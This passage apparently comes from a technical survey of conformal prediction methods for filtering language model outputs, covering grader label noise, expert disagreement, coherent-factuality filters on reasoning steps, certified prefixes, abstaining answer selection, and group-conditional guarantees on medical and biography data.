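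The same thing should happen with claims, and it can make the filter remove many true ones. Suppose every answer has eight true claims and two false ones, and the scorer is perfect, so every true claim scores above every false one. With correct labels, the filter could keep all eight true claims. If the grader instead mislabels each claim with probability 5%, independently of everything else, about a third of calibration answers contain a true claim marked as false. To reach a 90% target by the grader's labels, the threshold must rise so far that the filter keeps only about 26% of the true claims, along with none of the false ones. Anyone looking at that retention figure would probably blame the scorer, although the grader's errors caused the loss.

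However, Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any label noise, some scorer brings coverage below what clean labels would give. In a simulation, they relabeled the rarest classes as the most common one, and coverage fell. They note that something similar happens in medicine when annotators mark a rare abnormal case as normal. They conclude that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases.

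That conclusion seems too optimistic for language models that grade other language models. A false claim that sounds familiar may get a high score for the same reason the grader accepts it, especially if the scorer and grader are versions of one model. The grader then misses the highest-scored false claims, which are the ones that set the threshold. Testing on held-out prompts won't expose the problem if the same grader marks the test, because the measured error rate will stay within α.

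Correcting for noise requires knowing something about it. Einbinder and colleagues describe a worst-case correction that lowers α by nearly the total variation distance between the true and noisy labels, which they admit is hard to estimate. (The formula in their 2022 version has a plus sign, which would loosen the threshold.) Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, instead use the noise level to estimate what the scores would have been with clean labels, and get smaller sets on medical images while keeping the required coverage. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap for data that arrive in sequence, assuming the errors are uniform and their rate is known. A developer using a language model grader would have to learn the rate by comparing its labels with people's, and the errors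 are unlikely to be uniform.

### When the annotators disagree

Human labels are not always a fixed standard either. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions that dermatologists often disagreed about. The usual practice is to combine the experts' opinions into one label by a vote and calibrate on that, so the guarantee covers the voted label. When the researchers calibrated for 72% coverage this way, coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short by 10% on average.

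Suppose six of ten experts diagnose eczema and four diagnose psoriasis. If the majority label is used for grading, a set containing only eczema counts as a success, even though it omits the diagnosis of four experts. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on one person's label and tested against the majority label, and coverage was higher than promised. Calibrating on the majority label and testing against a single expert's label gave lower coverage than promised.

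Stutz and colleagues instead draw labels at random from the spread of expert opinion on each calibration case. The guarantee then applies to a label drawn the same way for the new case. Drawing several labels per case uses more of the annotations, but labels for the same case are related, so the cases are no longer exchangeable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that Stutz and colleagues' guarantee in this setting is 1 − 2α, so α = 0.1 gives 80%. Stutz and colleagues also stress that no method can guarantee coverage of the true diagnosis if the only labels are opinions.

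The reference for a generated X-ray report is in effect written by a randomly drawn radiologist, so a 90% guarantee covers agreement with only one radiologist at a time. If three radiologists had each written a reference, the share of outputs that pass against all three could be as low as 70%.

### How well language model judges agree with people

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates on labels from GPT-4o and compares 40 of them, from eight categories of questions, with human judgments. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.898, which corresponds to five disagreements. Most of these were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as incorrect, which is the safer kind of error. But with only 40 claims, even one false claim marked as true would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such claims at about 11%. The rate per output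 could be higher, because most outputs contain several claims.

Comparisons outside conformal prediction show similar or lower agreement. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) had two people label 150 answers from each of three question-answering datasets, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 82.6% to 93% of cases. *Truth in Contrast* (October 2026) tested a much newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on claims from biographies and still found disagreement. On 109 English claims, the judge agreed with people 75.7% of the time, while two people with web access agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Agreement with the judge was higher for German and Hindi biographies (85.9% and 83.1%, on 71 claims each), although the annotators were reading translations. With only eight biographies per language, these differences may be partly chance.

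The guarantee can fail if the judge is too lenient but not if it is too strict, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. If a judge disagrees with people on 10% of the kept claims because it is too strict, the guarantee holds but the user loses text. If it is too lenient on the same 10% and outputs keep five claims each, up to half of the outputs could contain a claim that people would reject.

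*GRID* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a judge that checks facts extracted from texts about computer security. Human reviewers rejected 12.4% of the facts that the judge had accepted and accepted 27.9% of those it had rejected. This means the judge wrongly accepted about 7% of all 191 facts and wrongly rejected about 13%. It is stricter than the reviewers overall, but it still accepts far too many wrong facts to be called conservative. The true error rates may be higher, because the reviewers saw the judge's verdict before recording whether they agreed, which may have swayed them.

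Cherian and colleagues used automatic grading for both of their datasets. Each medical question had a reference answer, written by a person or a language model, which they treated as the truth. For the questions from one source, K-QA, physicians had written 201 of the reference answers and a language model the rest. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also written the answers under test, judged whether the reference supported each claim. This grading could count a true claim as an error if the reference omitted it, or pass a false claim that the reference contained. A 90% guarantee in this experiment means that, 90% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo would judge every remaining claim to be supported by the reference. Grading errors may also have caused some of the filter's deletions, as in the example with the perfect scorer.

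For the biographies, a language model judged each claim against Wikipedia passages that a search function had selected. Its prompt also included its verdicts on earlier claims in the same biography. Cherian and colleagues did this to keep the verdicts consistent, but one wrong verdict can then influence the next.

### Calibrating without any correctness labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, leave out the grader. They turn each response into a vector of length 1 whose direction represents its meaning, and compare it with the other responses in a batch. For a batch of n responses, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between responses i and j, the score is

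atypicality of response i = 1 − √(Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ) / √n.

Suppose nine of ten responses give the same wrong answer in the same words, and the tenth is correct and has a completely unrelated vector. The nine wrong ones each have an atypicality of about 0.05, and the correct one has 0.68, so any filter based on this score will delete the correct response first.

Their basic theorem has the familiar form P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α, but Y is now the model's next response instead of the right answer, which it was in the exam example. C is the set of responses that are not too atypical. The theorem certifies only that a new response will probably resemble earlier ones. If 40% of a model's responses are wrong and the filter accepts at least 90% of all responses, then at least 30% of all responses are both wrong and accepted. Lowering α raises this minimum share of accepted errors.

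Pang and colleagues also have a theorem that can be applied to factuality. They calibrate the filter's strictness on earlier batches so that a chosen property holds for a new batch with probability at least 1 − α. In their factuality version, the property is that the kept responses have a lower median error score than the whole batch. A response's error score is its distance from the nearest reference answer under BERTScore, a text-similarity metric. This version therefore needs reference answers during calibration and is "label-free" only in later use. It certifies only an improvement in the median, so every response in the batch could still be wrong.

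The theorem also requires a batch that passes at one level of strictness to pass at every stricter level. Median improvement doesn't always meet this requirement. Suppose five responses, from most to least atypical, have error scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Deleting the first lowers the median from 0.8 to 0.5, but deleting the first two brings it back to 0.8.

The experiments mixed artificial noise into the responses for each question. Such noise is easy to detect by its atypicality, but a mistake that the model repeats in every response has an atypicality of zero and can't be detected this way.

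## Filtering steps of reasoning that depend on one another

Even a perfect grader can pass an argument that doesn't hold together if the grader judges each step separately. In one problem from the MATH benchmark, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. GPT-4's answer begins with these steps:

1. The slope between the second and third points is −3/2.
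2. The slope between the first and second points is −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving this gives p = 8.

The answer then gets q wrong, giving −16.5 instead of −21.5. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) shows, the claim-by-claim filter deletes the errors about q, but it also deletes step 2, which is true, and keeps step 3. Every remaining claim is true, so the loss is 0 and the output counts as a success under the theorem. But a reader can't tell where −9/(p − 2) came from or what "these" refers to. The frequency score can easily cause such gaps, because a true step gets a low score when other answers to the same problem use a different method.

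### A loss for the whole argument

The 2025 paper replaces the question of whether each claim is true with a stricter one about the ordered list of claims. An output y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if, for every i,

yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and the ground truth.

The ground truth is the set of claims an answer may assume without proof, and it depends on the question. An answer to a geometry problem may assume that √2 is irrational, but a proof of that fact may not. The researchers deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. A lenient grader could decide that step 3 above follows directly from the coordinates and pass the output without step 2. The certificate therefore depends on which steps the grader considers obvious, as well as on the grader's knowledge of the facts.

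A guarantee with this loss also certifies that each remaining step follows from what comes before it. It doesn't certify that the argument solves the problem, so a solution that stops halfway passes, as does a consistent argument about something irrelevant.

### Thresholds on a graph of steps

To delete steps without leaving gaps, the filter needs a record of which steps support which. GPT-4o takes the question and the numbered steps and draws an arrow from each step to those that rely on it. In the example, steps 1 and 2 both point to step 3, which points to step 4. The prompt includes an instruction to draw arrows between wrong steps too, so a false conclusion drawn from a false premise is marked as depending on that premise.

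Each step also gets a risk score, which is high when its frequency score is low. The filter first removes every step whose risk exceeds the threshold, then every step that depends on a removed one. Suppose the four steps have risks of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.3, the claim filter would keep steps 1, 3 and 4. The new filter keeps only step 1, because steps 3 and 4 depend on step 2. At a threshold of 0.6, it keeps all four. In effect, a step's risk becomes the highest among its own and those of the steps it depends on, so one high-risk early step can cause the filter to remove a long chain of later steps.

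A second scorer reduces this problem by averaging a step's own risk with the median risk of the steps that depend on it. This lowers step 2's risk from 0.6 to 0.425 because the two steps that depend on it have low risk scores. The researchers chose this equal weighting after trying others, and such a comparison strictly requires data separate from the calibration set.

For each calibration answer, the developer raises the threshold and records the risk at which the output first stops being coherently factual. With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the fifth smallest of these values becomes the cut-off, and the filter uses only thresholds strictly below it. If there are no ties, four of the 50 calibration answers then fail. The theorem is

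P(the filtered output is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α,

averaged over the calibration problems, the new problem and the answers to them. It needs only exchangeability. The arrows can be nonsense, and the bound still holds, provided that graders have judged the actual output at each threshold. Bad arrows then only cost text. The matching upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n+1) does require good graphs, and it also assumes that every original answer contains an error.

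Judging the actual outputs takes a lot of work because a ten-step answer can produce up to 11 of them, and a different scorer can produce a different set. For calibration, the researchers used a label that took less work. Annotators judged whether each step would be true if all the steps it depends on were true, and a subgraph passed if every step in it met that test. This takes one judgment per step, but it relies on GPT-4o's arrows. If GPT-4o misses an arrow, an output with a gap can pass, and the guarantee then covers the label rather than coherence itself.

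The researchers checked the first ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand and found all ten good enough for the theorem's upper bound. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. Only four of the first ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, were good enough.

### Results on MATH and FELM

The MATH experiment reused Mohri and Hashimoto's problems and GPT-4 answers. The new filter met its targets when people judged whole outputs for coherence. It reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed only about 10% of claims at a similar success rate, so the stricter loss seems to double the number of claims removed, but the comparison is rough because there were so few problems.

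Calibration that ignored the graph missed the coherence target. On FELM, a set of word problems, it fell short at every error level tested. The new filter was almost perfectly calibrated on FELM. Its small deviations may come from wrong graphs, since FELM had only the labels that took less work to produce.

Running the claim filter as usual and then deleting every step that depends on a deleted one removes the gaps in the reasoning. The second round of deletion also removes errors that the calibration did not account for, so the output is coherent more often than the user asked for. At a given target, this method keeps less text than calibrating on the graph from the start.

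At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as for the claim filter. The coherent outputs were a better starting point for another attempt. GPT made an error in 28% of solutions when it started from the question alone, in 10% when it completed a coherent output filtered at a 95% target, and in 26% when it completed an output filtered at the same target by the claim filter, which ignores dependencies.

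The method suits only text in which some claims are deduced from others. For biographies, GPT-4o's graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts such as a person's birthplace and profession don't follow from one another.

### Keeping everything up to the first doubtful step

A developer who doesn't want a model to draw the graph can assume that each step depends on all earlier ones. The filter then keeps every step up to some point and deletes the rest. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* found that this assumption kept less text on MATH than GPT-4o's graphs did at most error levels. It did better on FELM, probably because solutions to word problems are more linear.

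*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for returning an unbroken run of steps that starts at step 1. Such a prefix is valid if the dataset's annotation marks none of its steps as an error. The scorer gives every step a risk, and the system returns all steps before the first one whose risk exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold never shortens the prefix, so the loss is monotone and the rule from conformal risk control applies. With 300 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, the rule allows at most 14 of the calibration prefixes to contain an error.

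In one example, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the percentage of his cards that are now water cards. The model's first two steps correctly give an original total of 90 and a new count of 32 water cards. The third gives a new total of 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the eight lost cards. Its risk is 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the certified prefix consists of the first two steps. The last step, "Final answer: 31", has a risk of 0.000, presumably because it follows correctly from the wrong total. A filter that applied the same threshold to each step separately would have kept it.

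The guarantee is marginal:

P(the returned prefix contains an annotated error) ≤ α.

The probability averages over the calibration solutions and the new one, including the question, text and labels of each. Steps within a solution can depend on one another in any way, because the whole solution counts as one case. The table gives results at α = 0.05 with the best scorer for each dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the step labels | Average share of steps kept | Prefixes with a labeled error |
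|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Automatic checks and a stronger model | 97% | 4.3% |
| PRM800K | People | 90% | 4.6% |
| GSM8K | A stronger model | 82% | 5.1% |
| ProcessBench | First error in each solution | 47% | 4.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | Markup in the dataset | 28% | 5.1% |
| PRMBench | Fine-grained benchmark labels | 22% | 5.0% |

Much of the variation comes from how often the solutions contain errors. Only about 8% of the Arithmetic solutions have one, so returning all of them whole would succeed 92% of the time. On PRMBench, 96% of solutions have an error, and most of the text must be removed. The scorer also affects how much is kept. Random scores also met the target on Arithmetic but kept only 62% of the steps. On PRM800K, a scorer that used only surface features such as a step's length, position and punctuation kept 89%, almost as much as the best scorer. The long prefixes kept on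 that dataset may therefore result more from formatting than from detecting bad reasoning.

When a solution contains an error, the returned prefix excludes it much less than 95% of the time. On Arithmetic and GSM8K, the prefix included the error in roughly 30% to 38% of these solutions, depending on where the error occurred. The overall failure rate stays near 5% because most solutions contain no error. Solutions with ten or more steps failed 9.7% of the time.

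The prefix loss also ensures that no earlier step is missing, without relying on a graph that might be wrong. But the user loses everything after the first suspicious step, including correct calculations that don't depend on it. The method still keeps a little more than a rule that returns either the whole solution or nothing. At the same 5% target on GSM8K, prefixes kept 82% of steps and the all-or-nothing rule kept 78%. At a 2.5% target, there was no clear difference.

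Cheung and colleagues also had four small models continue from the prefixes. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, the final answers were right more often than with any other input tested, such as the question alone or the full solution. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the prefixes on both datasets. In one case, the prefix ended just before the wrong calculation 3(47) + 12 = 147, and Llama wrote the same wrong calculation. The certificate covers only the prefix, so it doesn't guarantee a final answer reached by continuing from it.

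### Choosing among whole answers instead of editing one

A filter can only delete, so a good solution with one bad step becomes an incomplete solution. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave the text alone and change which answer the system returns. Their method, from June 2026, works as follows:

1. The model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
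2. GPT-4o rates each step's chance of being right, assuming that the earlier steps are. The product of these ratings is the answer's score, so ten steps rated 0.95 give a score of 0.60.
3. The system discards every answer that scores below the threshold.
4. It returns one of the remaining answers at random, or it abstains. Abstention has a fixed weight of 0.1, and each of the 20 answers has a weight of 0.045.

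The system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass the threshold, 18% if ten pass, 53% if two pass, and always if none pass. This procedure approximates the "posterior", which is the model's own distribution of answers, with abstention added, restricted to those that pass the threshold.

The loss is 1 if the returned answer contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, including when the system abstains. For each calibration prompt, the developer computes the average loss directly from the 20 labeled answers and their weights. This average isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove a right answer and leave a wrong one. Emmenegger and colleagues make it monotone with the same adjustment as in conformal risk control, and found this made the rule only slightly more cautious.

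The marginal guarantee survives the change in sampling:

P(the system returns an answer with a false claim) ≤ α.

The bound averages over the calibration prompts and their answers, the new prompt and its 20 answers, and the final random choice. A poor scorer again doesn't affect validity. But the system must use the same procedure on new prompts as in calibration, with 20 answers and the same weight for abstention. If it instead samples directly from the restricted distribution, for example by drawing until an answer passes or an abstention comes up, the bound holds only in the limit as the number of answers per calibration prompt grows.

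Emmenegger and colleagues tested this second version with a limit of 50 draws. As a worst case, they counted every prompt on which the system ran out of draws as a false answer. With this counting, the error rate at high targets exceeded α when the weight on abstention was close to zero, but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. When the system instead abstained after running out, it met the target at every weight they tried.

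The loss is the same as the claim filter's, but it now applies to intact text, so no supporting step is removed and no model has to merge the remaining claims into prose. For math, the grader marks a step true if it follows correctly from the earlier ones, so a solution with no false steps is also a coherent argument. The drawback is that the system withholds whole answers instead of removing sentences. Even on a prompt that the model always answers correctly, the user gets a refusal one time in ten.

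Calibration also takes far more labels, because all 20 answers to each prompt need one. The experiments used 450 math problems and 632 biographies for calibration, or more than 21,000 answers. GPT-5.4 labeled them, so the 1 − α guarantee is about what GPT-5.4 would label acceptable.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, and both the new method and the claim filter met their targets. On math problems, the claim filter left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The new method left solutions complete more often at high targets, even counting abstentions as incomplete. Among the solutions it returned, the share with the right final answer rose with the target.

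GPT-5.4 rated the biographies that the new method returned as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones at high targets, but the claim filter had the better average rating when abstentions were included. The returned biographies were also slightly less likely to be error-free than the claim filter's nonempty outputs. When Llama has little information about a person, all 20 answers may contain errors, and the method can then avoid an error only by abstaining.

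## Claim filtering with guarantees by topic and a confidence level for each prompt

Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones. Cherian and colleagues used their 8,516 biographies to measure how this affects the fixed-level claim filter, which uses one threshold for everyone. They measured fame by visits to each person's Wikipedia page in January 2023, and counted a filtered biography as a failure if it kept more than three false claims. Failures were substantially more common for little-known people.

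About 21% of the people had fewer than 1,000 visits. If the target failure rate is 10% and every failure falls in this group, almost half of the group's biographies can fail while the marginal guarantee still holds. A user who asks about one of these people would prefer a guarantee for that prompt alone.

### Why a guarantee for every prompt leaves almost no text

The guarantee this user wants is

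P(no false claim survives | prompt) ≥ 1 − α, for every prompt,

whatever the distribution of prompts and answers. A filter can achieve this by deleting everything, but it can't do much better.

Suppose someone asks about a small museum, and the model correctly claims that it opened in 1911. In a second case, the museum opened in 1913 and everything else is the same, including the model's claim. The developer doesn't know which case is real, so the guarantee must hold in both. The claim is false in the second case, so the filter must delete it there with probability at least 1 − α.

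The filter can distinguish the two cases only if the museum prompt is in the calibration set. If one prompt in a million is about this museum and the calibration set has 1,000 prompts, the chance that it is included is about 0.1%. If it isn't included, the calibration data are identical in both cases and the scorer, which has no access to the truth, gives the claim the same score, so the filter treats the claim the same way. With α = 0.1, the filter must therefore delete the true claim at least 89.9% of the time. The same argument applies to every claim that could conceivably be false.

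Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result for inputs that never repeat exactly, where the 0.1% disappears. The result covers every procedure, conformal or not, and applies to easy and hard distributions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* has an earlier version for predicting numbers and labels, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same limit from the theory of hypothesis tests.

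Vovk also points out an exception for prompts that come up often, since a developer can calibrate on such a prompt alone. At α = 0.1, this takes at least nine judged answers to that prompt, which is feasible for a help desk's most common questions but not for most prompts. A developer can also assume that similar prompts have similar error rates and use data from neighboring prompts. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and the known results of this kind hold only as the amount of data grows without limit.

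Protecting only large groups of prompts doesn't help much either if the groups can be arbitrary. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a guarantee that the error rate is at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Lowering the overall error level to αδ achieves this. With α = δ = 0.1, the overall failure rate is at most 1%, so even if all the failures fall in a single group with 10% of the prompts, that group's failure rate is at most 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method with this guarantee gives shorter intervals on average. A claim filter would need a 99% target with these values, and most of the filters tested so far already remove most of the text at 95%.

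### Separate thresholds and weighted errors

A group-conditional guarantee holds separately within each of several groups of prompts named in advance:

P(no false claim survives | prompt in group G) ≥ 1 − α, for each listed G.

If the groups don't overlap, each can have its own threshold, calculated from its own calibration cases with the usual rank formula. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates a claim filter this way. But this leaves fewer calibration cases for each group, and at α = 0.1 the filter deletes every claim in a group with fewer than nine such cases.

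Separate thresholds don't work when groups overlap. A question about whether a person with diabetes should get the shingles vaccine belongs to both "vaccines" and "diabetes". Using the stricter of the two thresholds is safe but can remove far more claims than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a compromise that handles overlap. Let X stand for whatever the system knows about the prompt and the model's answer, such as the topic and the length, and let "success" mean that no false claim survives. They choose a class F of functions of X and require that

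E[ f(X) × (1{success} − (1 − α)) ] = 0, for every f in F,

where 1{success} is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With α = 0.1, the term in the inner brackets is 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure, so it averages to zero when one prompt in ten fails. The function f gives some prompts more weight than others in that average.

The condition is the ordinary marginal guarantee if F contains only constants, because all prompts then have equal weight. If F contains every function, the condition is equivalent to exact coverage for every prompt, which is impossible without empty outputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes choosing a smaller class as a partial way around this impossibility.

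For a group guarantee, f is an indicator, equal to 1 for prompts in the group and 0 for all others. Prompts outside the group then drop out of the average. Dividing what remains by the share of prompts in the group gives

P(success | prompt in G) = 1 − α.

F can contain an indicator for each group, along with all their weighted sums, and it doesn't matter whether the groups overlap.

F can also contain functions such as the length of a prompt. The guarantee then rules out a straight-line relationship between length and failure, but the success rate can still fall below the target at some lengths. Suppose that prompts have length 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and that F contains the constants and the length. Success rates of 85%, 100% and 85% then satisfy the condition for a 90% target. The differences from the target are −5, +10 and −5 points, which sum to zero, and multiplied by length they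 are −5, +20 and −15, which also sum to zero.

### Fitting a threshold that depends on the prompt

To meet the condition, Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function g(X) from the class F. For a claim filter, the procedure is:

1. Find the lowest safe threshold of each calibration answer, as in the fixed-level method.
2. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. Try a value s for it.
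3. Fit g to all n+1 values, including s, by minimizing a total cost. For each case, the cost is 1 − α times the shortfall if g is below the value, and α times the excess if g is above it.
4. Check whether s is at or below the fitted g for the new answer.
5. Repeat with other values of s. The largest one that passes the check is the cut-off for the new answer.

With α = 0.1, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. If g is a constant, the best fit therefore leaves about 10% of the values above it, and the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. With indicators for groups that don't overlap, the fit gives each group its own threshold. An efficient algorithm finds the cut-off directly, without trying every s.

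The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, a small change to g in the direction of any function f in the class can't reduce the loss. Raising g slightly adds α × f(X) to the loss for each value below g and subtracts (1 − α) × f(X) for each value above it, so the two totals must be equal. The weighted errors of all n+1 cases therefore sum to zero. When s is the new answer's true value, that answer enters the fit exactly as the calibration answers do. By exchangeability, its expected weighted error is then the average over all n+1 cases, which is zero.

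The balance isn't exact for values that lie on g itself. A randomized version of the cut-off corrects for this and gives equality. Cherian and colleagues prefer that version, although two runs on the same answer may then delete different claims. Without randomization, each group's success rate is at least 1 − α, and for continuous scores it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(prompt in G)).

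With five groups and 2,354 calibration cases, the last term is about half a percentage point for a group with 40% of the prompts and more than ten points for a group with 2%. At a 90% target, the upper bound for the smaller group then exceeds 100%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that deletes every claim in answers to that group's prompts.

Using too many functions has the same effect. Once there are more functions than cases, g can fit every point exactly for any value of s, so every s passes the check. The cut-off is then infinite and the output is empty.

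Including the trial value in the fit matters in practice. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an ordinary fit to the calibration cases alone fell notably short of the target when the number of functions was 5% to 10% of the number of cases, or 50 to 100 functions for 1,000 cases.

The group guarantee still averages over calibration sets. If a group with 47 cases (2% of 2,354) has its own threshold at a 90% target, its actual success rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across calibration sets, compared with about one point for a group with 942 cases. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves bounds for the ordinary fit that hold with high probability for the particular calibration set used, and for all listed groups at once. The main error term in these bounds scales with the inverse square root of the group's share of prompts,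 so it is about 4.5 times as large for a group that is 20 times as rare.

### Biographies of little-known people

In each of 200 trials, Cherian and colleagues calibrated the conditional method on 5,890 of the biographies and tested it on 2,500. They used a cubic function of page visits for g. The failure rate stayed close to its target at every level of fame, unlike the fixed-level filter's.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because success was measured in bands, such as 100 to 1,000 visits, and the class contained no indicators for those bands. The theorem guarantees only that the errors average to zero when weighted by visits, their squares and their cubes. The method also succeeded within the bands, but this is an empirical finding, which suggests that error rates change smoothly with fame. The lowest band, with fewer than 100 visits, contained only 1.5% of the people, or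 about 90 in each calibration set.

The method made the failure rates more equal by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. A reader who looks up an obscure person gets a shorter but more reliable biography than before.

### Learning a scorer with conditional boosting

The group guarantee doesn't improve the scorer, so Cherian and colleagues learn a better one on separate data before calibration. For the medical questions, the learned score is a weighted sum of four existing scores. Three come from Mohri and Hashimoto: the frequency score, the model's stated confidence and the claim's position in the answer. The fourth is the probability the model gives to the letter "T" when asked whether the claim is true or false.

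The goal is to find the weights that keep the most claims. Increasing a weight may raise the scores of true claims, but it may also raise those of false claims in the calibration answers, and with them the threshold. A claim survives only if its score rises above the threshold, so the search has to account for both movements. Conditional boosting does this in a loop:

1. Split the training data at random into two parts.
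2. With the current weights, fit the conditional threshold on one part.
3. Count the claims that survive in the other part.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that increases this count, and start again.

Finding that direction requires a derivative, and a count of surviving claims doesn't have a useful one. The method therefore replaces each claim's yes-or-no survival with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score passes the threshold. If g has d adjustable numbers, it normally passes exactly through d of the training points, and these points determine it. A small change in the weights moves those points, and one can calculate the threshold's derivative from how g moves with them.

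Step 2 uses the conditional threshold because boosting with a single threshold can produce too many errors on difficult cases. Cherian and colleagues showed this on artificial numerical data in which some outcomes were much more variable than others. Boosting that had to meet only a marginal target sometimes produced shorter intervals, but these rarely contained the outcome where variability was high. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target at all levels of variability. A text filter could similarly keep more claims on familiar topics while concentrating its permitted errors on unfamiliar ones.

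This learned scorer accounts for the rise in retention on the medical questions from 24% to 39%. Some of the gain could come from using four scores instead of one. But boosting also improved retention substantially compared with an equally weighted combination, so the learned weights contributed too.

### Lowering the promise to keep the text

A developer who wants to keep more text can also accept a higher error level. The level-adaptive method of Cherian and colleagues chooses an error level α(X) for each prompt and shows the user, with the answer, the promised probability p(X) = 1 − α(X). They aimed to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims.

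The system has to choose the error level before anyone knows which claims are true, so it learns to predict a suitable level. On part of the training data, Cherian and colleagues fitted the conditional filter at 50 error levels between 0 and 1. For each answer in another part, they recorded the smallest level at which the filter kept at least 70% of the claims and continued to do so at every higher level tested. They then fitted a function of X intended to equal or exceed this value for 85% of answers. They limited the result to between 0.1 and 0.5, which kept the guaranteed probability between 50% and 90%. If a prompt needs an error level above 0.5 to keep 70% of its claims, the filter deletes more than 30% of them.

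Calibration works as before, except that the cost in step 3 uses each case's own level α(X) instead of a common α. The guarantee becomes

E[ f(X) × (1{success} − p(X)) ] = 0, for every f in F.

If F contains an indicator for each combination of a group G and an interval I of promised probabilities, such as 70% to 80%, then

P(success | p(X) in I, prompt in G) = E[ p(X) | p(X) in I, prompt in G ].

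Suppose G is the set of vaccine questions, and the confidence levels between 70% and 80% in that group average 74%. Then 74% of the answers with those levels contain no false claim after filtering. Both sides of the equation average over the calibration set as well as over the new prompt, its answer and its labels. This rate is therefore not guaranteed for a particular calibrated system, though Cherian and colleagues expect the system's rate to be close to 74% when the calibration set is large.

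The guarantee ties success rates to the promised probabilities only if F contains functions of those probabilities. Suppose the system promises 60% for half of the prompts and 90% for the other half. If F contains only constants, the guarantee requires only an overall success rate of 75%, so both halves could succeed 75% of the time. In a simulation where F contained only constants, Cherian and colleagues found that the promised probability was uncorrelated with the true one. Adding a single term for the promised probability largely fixed this.

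### Results on medical questions

The medical experiment used 1,421 questions to learn the scorer and the confidence levels. The researchers then randomly split the remaining questions 100 times into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote and graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success if the grader found support for every claim left after filtering. A newer model would probably allow stronger guarantees for the same amount of text.

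| Scorer | Promised probability | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 90% for every prompt | 24% on average |
| Learned | 90% for every prompt | 39% on average |
| Learned | 50% to 85%, depending on the prompt | at least 70% in most answers |

The promised probabilities closely matched the success rates in all seven intervals, from 50–55% to 80–85%. They matched on average over 100 splits of the same 2,854 questions. A single split has only about 70 test answers per interval, too few to distinguish neighboring intervals reliably.

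A developer with one calibration set would also see some deviation from the promised success rate. If the 2,354 calibration cases were spread evenly, each interval would have about 340. If the fit used only the intervals, the actual success rate in each would have a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, so a promised rate of 63% could easily be 60% or 66% in a particular system.

The experiment also didn't test the full guarantee for combinations of group and interval, because its class had indicators for each source dataset and each interval but not for each pair. The promised confidence levels are therefore right on average within each dataset and within each interval. But answers from one dataset with a promised level of 70–75% could still be less reliable than that if answers from another dataset in the same interval were more reliable. Adding indicators for the pairs would fix this,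 but Cherian and colleagues warn that such a large class slows the computation and can reduce retention.

If the goal for the biographies had been to keep 80% of the claims with no false ones among them, the confidence level would rarely have exceeded 50%. The main biography experiments allowed three false claims, so a confidence level of 80% there means that a biography probably contains no more than three false claims, which is a much weaker guarantee than a reader would assume from the number alone.

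### Choosing groups, and acting on a promise of 63%

Group guarantees are most useful when a service knows in advance which distinctions matter and can recognize them from the prompt. A medical service could group questions by its main specialties, or separate questions about children from those about adults. About 100 judged answers per group give a standard deviation of three percentage points at a 90% target, so 20 groups of equal size require 2,000.

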